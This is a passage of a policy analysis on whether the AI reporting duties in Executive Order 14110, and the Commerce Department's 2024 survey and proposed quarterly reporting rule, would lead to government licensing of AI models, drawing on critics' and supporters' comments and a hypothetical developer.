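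It is less clear whether Section 705 would survive another lapse. The expiry clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter*, ends all of Title VII except three sections, and Section 705 is not one of them. Yet under Section 705's own terms, the power lasts while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The most likely way to reconcile the two is to let officials keep investigating matters that arose under the act, since the information must still serve its enforcement or administration. Starting a new reporting programme for AI companies during a lapse would be much harder to justify.

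A separate law, 10 U.S.C. 4818, gives the president almost the same power in almost the same words, and the passage reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Data collection authority of President* has no expiry date. The law covers only information needed to administer certain chapters of the law on the armed forces, so a president who used it for AI developers would face the same argument about purpose. It too lets the president collect information, and the powers it lists do not include approving or forbidding what a company does.

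## Who predicted licensing, and how the argument ran

Most people who warned that Executive Order 14110 would bring licensing made a political argument rather than a legal one. They thought that once companies were reporting to the government, officials would find it easier to demand more, and companies and voters would find it harder to object.

A few critics warned of licensing or permission requirements, while many more said only that Biden had exceeded his powers or burdened the industry. Some supporters of the order hoped it would lead to licensing.

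### Critics who spoke of licensing or permission

The clearest prediction appeared in the libertarian magazine *Reason* on 31 October 2023, the day after the signing. *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'* first complained that the reports would slow down testing at large companies and drive out small ones. Its "even bigger worry" was that the testing orders would "quickly evolve into the digital equivalent" of the FDA's scheme for approving drugs. That is a prediction of full licensing, because nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. But the article gave no reason to expect the change.

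Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said he was "quite concerned" about the reporting requirements in remarks to CNBC on 2 November, which Newsio (2023) reposted. He also feared that hype about AI's dangers would lead to "reporting and licensing requirements that crush open source". He described both kinds of rule as results of hype, and did not say that reporting would lead to licensing. If hype was the cause, repealing the reporting duty would have done little to prevent licensing as long as the hype lasted.

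Andrew Ng again discussed licensing and reporting together after the order, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He argued that large companies had an interest in spreading fear so that governments would require licences or burdensome reports, which would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought regulating models by the computing power used to train them made no more sense than regulating electric motors by horsepower, since a small motor can also go into a weapon. Yet he asked Congress to require more transparency from companies with many users, so he did not object to every reporting duty.

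Ng expected the order's reporting duty to grow. According to a blogger's summary of his posts, Data Science Central's *We are seeing a bunch of AI regulatory announcements*, he argued that small companies would eventually reach the threshold, because "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", and that reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome over time. Both predictions are about reporting rather than licensing.

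Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described licensing without using the word. In *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published the day the order was signed, he warned that the country could end up imposing "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips before any new product or service could launch". He was describing where the order and other recent administration statements might together lead, and he did not single out the reporting duties. He used the phrase "a sort of back-door regulatory regime" mainly for voluntary guidance, including NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which he thought agencies might gradually make compulsory. He was more concerned about the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, which he thought might become the country's de facto AI regulator.

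Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House hearing on 21 March 2024 that the order marked a shift from a "permissionless" approach to technology, in which people may launch a new product without asking first, towards "a more permissioned or precautionary approach" like Europe's (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, hearing transcript, 2024). She was describing the general direction of policy rather than the reporting duties in particular.

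At least one critic, a man named Shaabana quoted in LinuxInsider, thought the order already required approval. He said that companies would have to report the training of a model and get it "approved by the U.S. government". The order required no approval. The blogger thezvi, who collected the first week's responses in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, joked that some critics seemed to be reading a different order, one that had "travelled back in time from a possible 2026".

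### Critics who spoke of overreach or burden

NetChoice, a lobbying group for technology companies, came close to describing licensing. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, issued on the day of the signing, its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" and warned that government officials could now shut down any investment in AI on a whim. A licensing body could do that, but Szabo did not say that approvals would follow, and section 4.2 gave no official the power to shut anything down.

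Investors and founders worried mostly about cost. On 3 November a group of academics, venture capitalists and heads of AI startups published an open letter to Biden. Le writes in *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* that they feared the order would stifle innovation and that its vague definition of a dual-use foundation model would impose heavy reporting duties on small companies. Two days earlier, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics had made a similar complaint in *Biden's AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* (2023), where he doubted that fully open-source projects could survive if developers had to pay for legal compliance.

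These fears were premature, because no open-source project was near 10^26 operations, and a company that could afford a run of that size could also afford to write the report. The fears make more sense as predictions that the threshold would fall or that computing would become much cheaper. A fund manager at In-Q-Tel, which invests in startups on behalf of the intelligence agencies, told a conference in December that small startups were afraid. He asked of the reporting requirement, "Would that be too much?" (The Washington Times, 2024).

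In the same article, published on 1 January 2024, Thierer made a prediction much closer to de facto licensing. He expected officials to govern AI "off the books" through informal pressure and threats, which he compared to a sword of Damocles. "The sword need not fall to do the damage," he said, because a company that fears the president will probably do what the president wants. By this argument, the government would need neither a licensing law nor, strictly, the reports, since officials can pressure any company they know of.

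By the time of the March hearing, most of the criticism concerned Biden's authority. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, said the reporting regime appeared to be illegal and Biden's new powers had "no logical sunset", because AI was not a temporary emergency. She cited a February letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Defense Production Act let the government promote production but not "gatekeep". That word suggests licensing, but Mace applied it to the reports the order already required.

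Thierer (2024) also testified that day. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, he accused Biden of treating new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", which describes drug approval better than a duty to file reports. He mentioned licensing only in a footnote, where he asked Congress not to add a "burdensome licensing regime" to the existing agencies.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC who was then at the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group for emerging technologies, counted 136 separate deliverables in the order, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the reporting duties would produce piles of paperwork and "a legal precedent for unilateral Presidential regulation of the economy". He did not predict licences,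 but the argument that the duties would lead to licensing depends heavily on his point about precedent.

Among the critics who wrote or testified in those five months, only Reason's writer clearly said that the duties themselves would turn into an approval system. Ng, Thierer and Huddleston feared something like licensing but blamed it on a wider trend.

### Supporters who hoped for the same path

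Critics could point to people who wanted the order to lead further. Maia Hamin of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, said that the order might lead to "something like a regime for pre-release testing" of highly capable models before Congress had acted. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, quoted her remark in *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators* as evidence of a plan to bypass Congress, and replied that if the country took that path, Congress should chart it. Hamin did not quite predict licensing, since a developer can test a model before release without needing to pass, but a testing regime would be a large step towards licensing.

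In Public Citizen's *Biden's New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, Robert Weissman, the consumer group's president, called the order "only a first step" in the long process of regulating AI. Gary Marcus, who in May had asked senators for a safety review like the FDA's, thought the order was a good start but did not go far enough. In *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, he called the order's focus on foundation models "plainly too narrow".

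The blogger thezvi, who had no role in the administration and believes that sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone, openly agreed that the order was in part "absolutely a move to lay groundwork for regulating computing power". He wrote that governments would at some point need costly safety requirements or outright prohibitions. In his view, the ability to interfere with AI development was the point.

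Some supporters thought the order was too weak to lead to further regulation. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, had welcomed it as the beginning of a disclosure system, which he called "a necessary precursor to effective regulation". In an update to his *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, he explained that he had become far less positive after reading the full text, because the duties would not affect existing services such as ChatGPT. His remarks are good evidence that some advocates wanted the government to go further, but much weaker evidence that it would, since wanting further regulation does not show that the order made it easier to achieve.

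### The argument in steps

None of the critics set out the whole argument in order. Put together from their remarks, it goes like this:

1. The reports give the government a list of AI developers and a staff whose job is to watch them.
2. Officials can lower the thresholds and add questions without asking Congress, so the duty spreads to more companies.
3. Each extension, like the original use of the Defense Production Act, becomes a precedent that makes the next step look small.
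4. The largest AI companies want licences, or can easily afford them, and will not resist.
5. Therefore the government will come to license AI models.

The conclusion would not be certain even if the four claims before it were true. In his Senate statement, Ng recommended testing alarming forecasts by listing the steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. He used this method to estimate the chance of an AI takeover that wipes out humanity and got one in ten million. The method is just as useful for testing his own side's prediction of licensing. If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be only about 24 percent, even though each step was likely. The 70 percent is only for illustration, and licensing might also arrive without some of the steps, for instance over the objections of the largest companies.

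However, someone who opposes licensing can sensibly oppose even a cheap and harmless reporting duty without thinking it likely to lead to licensing. Suppose that reporting raises the chance of licensing from 10 to 20 percent, and that licensing would cost developers 50 times as much as reporting. The added risk then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50, or five times the cost of the reports themselves. thezvi, who supported the order, called slippery-slope arguments "usually valid" and cited environmental reviews and research ethics boards, which he said had grown until they did great harm. He did not expect the same to happen to the AI reports but thought it was possible.

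The dispute is mostly about whether, and by how much, a reporting duty raises the chance of licensing. Law professor Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2003) examines how one decision can make another more likely. He says a slippery slope exists when a decision that a person may like makes it more likely that other people will later take a second decision that the person opposes. One of his main examples is gun registration, which might lead to confiscation. He describes several ways this can happen, of which lowered costs, changed attitudes and tolerance of small changes matter most here.

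### Lists, staff and lower costs

The reporting duties would have made licensing easier to introduce, just as a gun register makes confiscation easier because police know which houses to visit. An agency that licenses AI models needs to know who trains them, how to define them in law and whom to contact, and the reporting duties would have supplied all of this.

They would also have supplied a vocabulary for later rules. A reader who commented on thezvi's post thought the order mattered mainly because it brought terms such as "model weights" and compute thresholds into government. He compared this to restaurants, where a new fire safety standard is fairly easy to pass if the law already has a concept of a restaurant, and much harder if the standard has to explain what one is.

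The reply is that the hard parts of licensing are deciding how safe a model must be and getting the legal power to refuse one. Listing the AI developers was easy by comparison, because only a handful of companies could afford a reportable model in 2023 and anybody who read the news could name most of them. Reports do not help at all with getting the legal power. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly require new legislation. They added that existing laws, with the Defense Production Act among the most promising, might achieve some of its goals.

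Reports could help officials set the standards. If Larkfield and its competitors had filed their test results for five years, officials would have known what a typical result looked like and could have set a minimum below it. Chilson made a related point about guidance in general, warning companies that voluntary documents "lay the groundwork for follow-on action". He cited the FTC, which has used established best practices to decide whether a company that suffered a data breach had acted unfairly. The critics were therefore right about cost, but more because of the test results than the list.

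A reporting duty can also make licensing less likely by taking its place. Officials who already know what Larkfield is doing have less reason to demand a veto, and politicians who want to show they have acted can point to the reports. Something like this happened with company shares. By 1933, several states let an official refuse an offering he thought unsound, but Congress chose to require disclosure and leave the judgment to buyers. Federal law still works broadly that way.

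Drug regulation, by contrast, did become a licensing system, which is presumably why Reason's writer chose it. From 1938, companies had to submit evidence of a drug's safety, and they could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA did not object. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve each drug first. This example only partly supports the critics, because the FDA could refuse a drug from 1938 onwards, so the system did not begin as a mere reporting duty. Congress also passed both laws after medicines had caused terrible injuries.

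Whether the reports replaced licensing or prepared for it would probably have depended on what they contained. Reports of nothing alarming would have reassured people, but a report that a model had helped a tester design a pathogen would have led to immediate calls for the power to stop the model. Without a reporting duty, though, the same model might have reached the public without anyone noticing the danger, and an actual disaster would have been a stronger argument for licensing than a report.

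### Thresholds and small changes

People often ignore a change that is small compared with the rules they already live under. Volokh argues that a government can make large changes through a series of small ones, because opponents never find a step that seems worth a fight. The compute threshold suited this tactic because an official could have cut it from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and later to 10^24 without giving the companies already reporting a new reason to complain. Cheaper computing would also have brought more companies under the rule without any official decision, which was Ng's argument about the pocket watch.

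thezvi accepted that an unchanged threshold would catch more and more companies, but thought that a company with an obviously safe system could write down the size of its run, the location and the standard tests, and be done. He also suggested that the threshold might have to come down, since better algorithms would make a run of 10^26 operations more dangerous each year. A critic could fairly take this as confirmation.

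Lower thresholds, however, only widen the reporting duty, and they may even make licensing harder to introduce. A licence that affects five companies has only five obvious potential opponents, some of which may welcome it, while one that affects 500 has opponents in many congressional districts. People would also notice a change from reporting to approval, since Larkfield's investors would see if its chips stood idle while it waited for approval.

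The response to the order is evidence against this mechanism. Biden asked a few companies for reports, and within five months he had faced an open letter, a protest by 20 attorneys general and a hostile hearing. A reader of thezvi argued for pushing back at once, before officials had ratcheted up the requirements. That is a sound strategy, but if enough people follow it, reporting duties will no longer tend to lead to licensing.

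### Precedent and changed attitudes

A law can change people's views about what the government ought to do. Many people assume that an existing rule probably has a good reason behind it, and after some years they judge new rules against it. If Larkfield had reported every training run for a decade, a requirement to wait for an answer might have seemed like a small change in procedure. The missing sunset that Mace pointed out matters because a duty that never expires has time to become normal.

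In Chilson's argument, legal precedent influences judges and government lawyers rather than voters. Once one president has used the Defense Production Act on AI models, the next can cite him. This happened to some extent. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in 2026, a comment on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that Volokh founded, described Biden's precedent as one that "cuts both ways" for the company. But its author stressed that Biden had used only the act's power to gather information, while the Pentagon was probably threatening to use Title I, which compels companies to act. The author called this "an enormous escalation", so Biden's precedent evidently did not extend to compelling companies to act.

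Attitudes can also harden against a policy because of how a president introduced it. Many Republicans came to see the reports as Biden's personal overreach, which made abolishing them more attractive. Thierer pointed out in another footnote to his testimony that a different president could change the order "with the stroke of a pen". He meant this as a reason for Congress to act, but it is also a good reply to the fear that the duties would become entrenched. Many rules that ratchet upwards over decades, such as environmental reviews, rest on acts of Congress, which are much harder to repeal than an executive order.

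### What the large companies wanted

Reporting duties could also strengthen the people who want licensing. Ng's ladder is an argument of this kind, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, went further, calling the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. If reports burdened small developers more than large ones, the industry would gradually be reduced to companies that could cope with regulation, and nobody with money would be left to oppose licensing. An analyst at Goldman Sachs agreed with the first part of this argument, writing that early regulation might favor large companies, which could absorb the cost of complying.

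Large companies appeared friendly to the order. Axios (2023) reported that technology groups "lined up to praise" it, though the groups added that its success would depend on how agencies carried it out. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for licensing only months earlier.

But the large companies were not united. The Washington Times (2023) noted that NetChoice, which attacked the order on the first day, had Amazon, Google and Meta as members. Meta gave away the weights of its models, which a licensing requirement would have made difficult. Praise for a reporting duty also does not show that a company wants licensing, because a company that fears licensing has good reason to welcome a less burdensome alternative and to be seen complying with it. Companies that do want licensing can ask Congress directly, as Altman did before the order, so their lobbying supports the broad forecast at least as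 much as the causal one.

### How to test the two forecasts

The prediction that the reporting duties would lead to licensing would be confirmed only if licensing arrived and there was evidence that the duties had helped cause it. The best evidence would be an official using a report to delay or stop a model, or a licensing rule that relied on the reports, the reporting staff or the legal precedent. Licensing coming after the reporting duties would be weak evidence, since the hype that Ng complained about, or a real increase in danger, could have caused both.

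The broad forecast is easier to confirm, because the route does not matter. Any licensing rule for training or release would count, and so would de facto licensing if it became regular practice. Several possible events would affect the two forecasts differently:

| Event | Causal forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Officials use reports filed under the order to hold back models | Strong support | Strong support |
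| Congress creates a licensing body and gives it the reporting staff and their records | Support | Strong support |
| A licensing rule under another law reuses the order's compute threshold | Weak support | Support, for the activity that the rule covers |
| A president demands approval because of a new danger and makes no use of the reports | Evidence against | Strong support |
| The duty runs for many years and nobody needs approval | Strong evidence against | Evidence against |
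| A president ends the duty before any licence appears | Evidence against, but incomplete | Almost no bearing |

The last row describes what happened in January 2025. The early end of the duties cannot refute the claim that they would have led to licensing had they lasted, but it does count against the critics' assumption that such duties are hard to remove. It also means that the causal forecast never got its fullest test, in which companies would have reported for a decade while officials gradually asked for more.

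Both forecasts are vaguely worded. Thierer wrote that "the danger exists" and Ng that he was "very worried", and neither gave a probability or a date. Some official will eventually hold up a model, so a forecast that any such case could confirm would be nearly uninformative. The broad forecast should therefore count as correct only if approval becomes a regular condition of training or releasing certain kinds of models. One company postponing one release after a call from Washington would not meet that test, but it would be met if competitors also started waiting for such a call.

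## The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly reports

The Commerce Department assigned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its office for export controls and defense industry surveys, to collect the reports. BIS sent AI developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, but the proposal was still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

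### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued the survey on 26 January, two days before the order's deadline. It went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, according to the notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) described it as a one-off survey of selected companies. BIS later called it a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

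In the notice, BIS did not name the recipients, reproduce the questions or summarize the answers. The best clues to the questions come from comments on the proposed rule by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members. SIIA asked BIS to improve parts of the survey that evidently covered the model's scores on general benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators, and when a company would pause. It wanted less attention to the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment. It also wanted BIS to recognize that outside evaluators can rarely decide whether a model is suitable for release.

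BIS therefore seems to have asked companies who, if anyone, could stop a model. A licensing official would want to know the same thing, and a critic who had seen the questions could have cited them as a sign that licensing was coming. But the questions concerned each company's own procedures. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, had answered that it had no plans to pause for any reason, BIS could have done nothing about it.

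The answers may also have been hard to compare. Companies can calculate training compute in several ways, and according to SIIA the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed on a common method only after BIS sent out the survey. In September BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, a strangely wide range given that it had just surveyed the industry. BIS may have kept the estimate vague to protect the respondents, since competitors could have learned a good deal from an exact figure as low as one or two.

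Biden's officials again described the duty as stricter than it was. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar". Companies did not yet have to comply with a common standard on the tests, as Boak noted, and the survey did not create one.

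### What the proposed rule required

BIS announced the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, published it two days later and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have added a section on AI to the regulations under which BIS surveys defense industries. Its legal basis was Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which covers collecting information.

Much of the notice explains what the reports had to do with defense. BIS wrote that manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft more maneuverable and to filter noise out of radar signals, and that the military would need to build the largest models into such products. The government therefore had to know how many companies could supply those models and whether an enemy could disable them. It also had to know whether the models were reliable, since an erratic one could cause fatal accidents. The red-team results would help the defense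 industry prepare for adversaries who used the models to develop weapons. This answers the objection that safety tests have little to do with military supply better than the order did, although it broadens the idea of supply to include what an enemy might do.

The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres counted too. Lawyers at Steptoe (2024) noted that BIS mentioned foreign branches but not subsidiaries, which suggested that a subsidiary formed abroad would be exempt.

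A covered person would have had to email BIS every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, if it was training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete, and BIS could keep sending it back. The company would have seven days to reply to any further questions, unless BIS allowed it longer.

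The questions had to cover the order's three subjects: training, model weights and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, "other information" about the models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security, and in the notice it wrongly listed all four as requirements of the order. The proposed text also stated that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics, so BIS could have asked about almost anything.

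Leaving the system would have taken much longer than joining it. A company with no more large training runs or new computing clusters would still have had to confirm this to BIS in a short email each quarter for seven quarters, nearly two years, before it could stop. BIS's traditional industry surveys, such as one on artificial intelligence that Bullock found it had carried out in 1994, end when the agency has finished its assessment. The proposed reports had no end date, so officials could have changed what they asked, and why, as the technology developed.

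BIS promised to keep the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires. It estimated the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. It did not expect the proposal to affect small businesses, because every company above the thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company.

### Wider or narrower than the order

BIS kept the order's main threshold and altered several other conditions.

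| Condition | Executive order | Proposed rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, for "any AI model" | Slightly wider |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey | Narrower |
| Links between a cluster's machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second | Narrower |
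| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition | Wider |
| Speed of a cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | Narrower on some readings |
| Future plans | Any "intent to develop" a model | Activity planned within six months | Narrower and clearer |
| Subjects of the questions | Three | The same three, and other information on safety or national security | Wider |

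The words "any AI model" would have settled the law firms' disagreement about harmless models. Larkfield could no longer have argued that its run of 2 × 10^26 operations did not count because the model posed no serious risk. BIS also dropped the condition about a single data centre, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two sites, provided the link between them was fast enough.

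By excluding sparsity, the chip's shortcut for multiplications by zero, BIS ruled out the lowest estimate of a reportable cluster, about 25,300 H100 chips. But it still did not specify a number format, so the owner of 70,000 H100s would have been as unsure as before whether to report them.

Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. A chip can do this in one step, but BIS specified that the step counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one might have put a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations at 0.75 × 10^26 and concluded that it did not have to report.

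The changes probably had little effect on the number of companies covered, but they expanded what BIS could ask those companies. Critics had expected the compute threshold to fall, but BIS left it unchanged the first time it could have lowered it. BIS predicted that more companies would reach the thresholds as AI spread, but wrote that updating the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities", so it was evidently thinking of raising the thresholds as well as lowering them. The critics were more accurate about the questions, as BIS had added a new subject within a year of the order.

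### A year of reports for one developer

Suppose the rule had become final and Larkfield decided one December to start its $200 million run on 1 March. Its cluster's maximum speed is exactly the threshold, and it works at 40 percent of that speed, so the run takes 58 days. The company tests the finished model in early June and finds that it gives a novice useful help with making a pathogen. It adds a safeguard and releases the model on 20 June.

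| Date | Under the proposed rule | Under a licence to train and release |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Larkfield emails BIS about the planned run | Larkfield has applied for a permit |
| 21 February | It answers the questions BIS sent on 22 January | It waits for a decision |
| 1 March | **It starts training, whatever BIS thinks of the answers** | **It cannot start without the permit** |
| 15 April | It notifies BIS again while the run continues | It must keep to the permit's conditions |
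| 20 June | **It releases the model** | **It cannot release the model without approval** |
| 15 July | It reports the run, which ended on 28 April | It reports as its licence requires |
| 21 August | It sends BIS the June test results | **An official can withdraw the licence** |
| 15 October | It confirms that it has no large runs under way or planned | It may still need a licence to keep selling the model |

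Under a licensing system, the government could have stopped Larkfield on 1 March and again on 20 June, and could have taken the model off the market in August. The proposed rule gave BIS no such power at any of those points. If BIS had found the February answers incomplete, Larkfield would have had to correct them within 14 days, but it could have started training in the meantime.

The quarterly timetable was also a poor basis for de facto licensing. Larkfield would have answered its spring questions by 22 May, before the alarming test, and would not have had to report the result until two months after the release. A company that decided on 16 January to start a run on 1 March would not have had to tell BIS until 15 April. By then, the run would have been over if the company could train at the cluster's theoretical maximum.

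Officials might still have influenced Larkfield. Steptoe told its clients that BIS could not require any particular safety measure, but it thought companies might choose to review their procedures after receiving the questions, because the government's analysis of their answers could affect future policy. It also suggested reviewing security and testing before the rule became final. This mild influence would have become de facto licensing only if companies had begun to wait for BIS's reaction before going ahead.

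The cost would have been small. Dividing 5,000 hours by 15 companies gives 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, Larkfield would have paid about $67,000, or 0.03 percent of the cost of its run. Even if the work had taken ten times as long as BIS estimated, the share would have been 0.3 percent.

### What BIS might do with the information

The best textual evidence for the licensing prediction is BIS's explanation of why it wanted the reports. BIS wrote that the government had to "take actions as needed" to make sure these models were safe and reliable. The reports would help the government decide whether action was needed to make the defense industry's products the safest and most secure in the world, and to ensure safeguards against the theft or misuse of models. BIS did not define "action", and the word could include a requirement to obtain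 approval.

Some lawyers drew a conclusion similar to the critics'. Mayer Brown, which had no obvious stake in the argument, told clients in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) that the reports would give BIS a view of activity that "may warrant imposition of further AI licensing controls". It was probably thinking of export licences, which BIS already had the power to require, because it had just described BIS's controls on the equipment and technology behind advanced AI. Another firm, Dorsey (2024), wrote more explicitly that the rule did not itself restrict anything but would collect information that could lead to further regulation of "cross-border" AI activities.

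In the same notice, BIS also wrote that the reports would show whether action was necessary "to stimulate development" of these models, and whether the defense industry needed investment. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm with many technology clients, took this as a sign of possible government funding. The Defense Production Act supports that reading, because it gives the president money to spend on suppliers but no power to license them.

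In its press release, BIS went a little further than in the notice, calling the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposed rule contained no such standards, and information alone cannot ensure that anyone meets them. Someone at BIS may have expected standards to follow, or may have just wanted the release to sound impressive.

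These passages show that BIS saw the reports as a basis for later decisions and did not rule out restrictions. They do not show a plan to require approval for training or release, since almost any agency that collects information expects to act on some of it.

### Comments from supporters

Supporters of the rule were the most open about where it might lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, welcomed the reports partly because the information might be crucial to "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development". MIRI (2024) wanted BIS to ask companies how they would shut down a computing cluster in an emergency and how they would decide that a model was too dangerous to continue. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours.

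MIRI also recommended that a company that unexpectedly decided on a large training run tell BIS promptly, for example within a week, so that developers would have no incentive to start risky runs just after a quarterly report. In the longer term, MIRI recommended shortening the interval between reports if training runs became shorter.

MIRI pointed out that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. BIS would have had to cut the reporting threshold eightfold to keep covering models of the same ability. That would have brought in many more companies, so BIS could not have kept doing this for long while also limiting the number of companies, as it hoped its updates would.

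Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, proposed an even larger system. His *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024) called the rule "a promising first step" and recommended a registry of large collections of AI chips. Chip makers would report big sales, and cloud companies would check the identity of their American customers. The government would later verify the registry with mechanisms built into the chips. He wrote that with these mechanisms, "future measures like licensing" could permit approved uses of hardware and software and revoke permission from people who broke the terms.

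Chaudhry's comment describes a route to licensing that starts with reports from developers, adds a registry of chips and checks on the registry, and ends with chips that work only with permission. This is much more specific than anything the critics had written in 2023. But BIS had not asked for the plan, and each stage after the reports would have needed a new decision. The comment is good evidence that an influential supporter saw reporting as a foundation for licensing, but weak evidence that the government did.

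Other supporters wanted further rules without asking for licences. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. It warned that the reports were "no guarantee that companies will act responsibly" and called for mandatory safety measures or clearer legal liability. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could also report to BIS. Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe AI, supported the proposal in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* as a clear way to carry out the order.

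### Comments from industry and opponents

The industry groups mostly accepted that there would be reports but objected to the details. SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted them once or twice a year instead of quarterly, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. It pointed out that BIS had not explained whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was still using.

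All three groups thought that BIS had underestimated the work at 333 hours per company. That figure is the minimum BIS expected, because it assumes that all 15 companies have to report, but the Chamber called it the maximum. If only five reported, the same 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 each. The groups were probably right that the reports would take longer than 333 hours, since engineers, testers, lawyers and sales forecasters would all have to supply answers, but their members could easily have afforded the extra work.

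Their worry about security was more serious, because a collection of details about how every leading developer guards its model weights would be a very attractive target for thieves. BIS wanted companies to email their notifications, and SIIA warned that even encrypted attachments are at risk if an intruder gets into the inbox that also holds the password. The groups asked BIS to protect the reports better and to exempt them explicitly from freedom-of-information requests.

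The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, accepted that the information would be useful but thought computing power was a poor way to decide who must report. It preferred thresholds based on what a model can do. It also worried about open-source projects, where it is often unclear who owns or possesses the model. The concern is reasonable for projects with many informal contributors, though few such projects could have paid for a training run of 10^26 operations.

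The developers raised no basic objection. Bullock reported that Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer and better security. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information and to use it only "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", the purpose given in the order. This restriction on use would have been the most useful protection against the slippery slope that critics feared, because BIS could not have freely reused the reports for some later scheme. OpenAI was apparently not opposed to licensing in principle, since its chief executive had asked the Senate for AI licensing in May 2023, but it wanted to limit BIS's discretion.

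The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, made the main demand for withdrawal, calling the reports "ongoing and indefinite" and an abuse of emergency powers. Its analyst Thomas Kimbrell thought they set "a dangerous precedent". The foundation worried about how presidents might use emergency powers, and did not mention licensing when it announced its comment. The objection dates back at least to 1992, when, Bullock notes, President George H.W. Bush complained that collecting industrial data under Section 705 in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

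By October 2024, supporters of the rule, rather than its critics, were writing about halting development or licensing hardware. The four industry and technology groups did not mention licensing in their comments. Companies that had seen the survey seem to have been more concerned about deadlines and leaks than about losing the freedom to train models.

### The advice on open models

The order had also asked the Commerce Department whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. This question was much closer to licensing than anything in the survey, because a restriction on publishing weights could easily take the form of a permit requirement. In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the department on telecommunications and internet policy, published a notice, reproduced on govinfo, asking the public about the risks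 and benefits of open-weight models and how policy should treat them.

NTIA published its report on 30 July, six weeks before the proposed rule appeared. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restricting the availability of open weights or to rule out restrictions for good. It advised the government not to impose restrictions for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act. The possible actions included limits on access to models.

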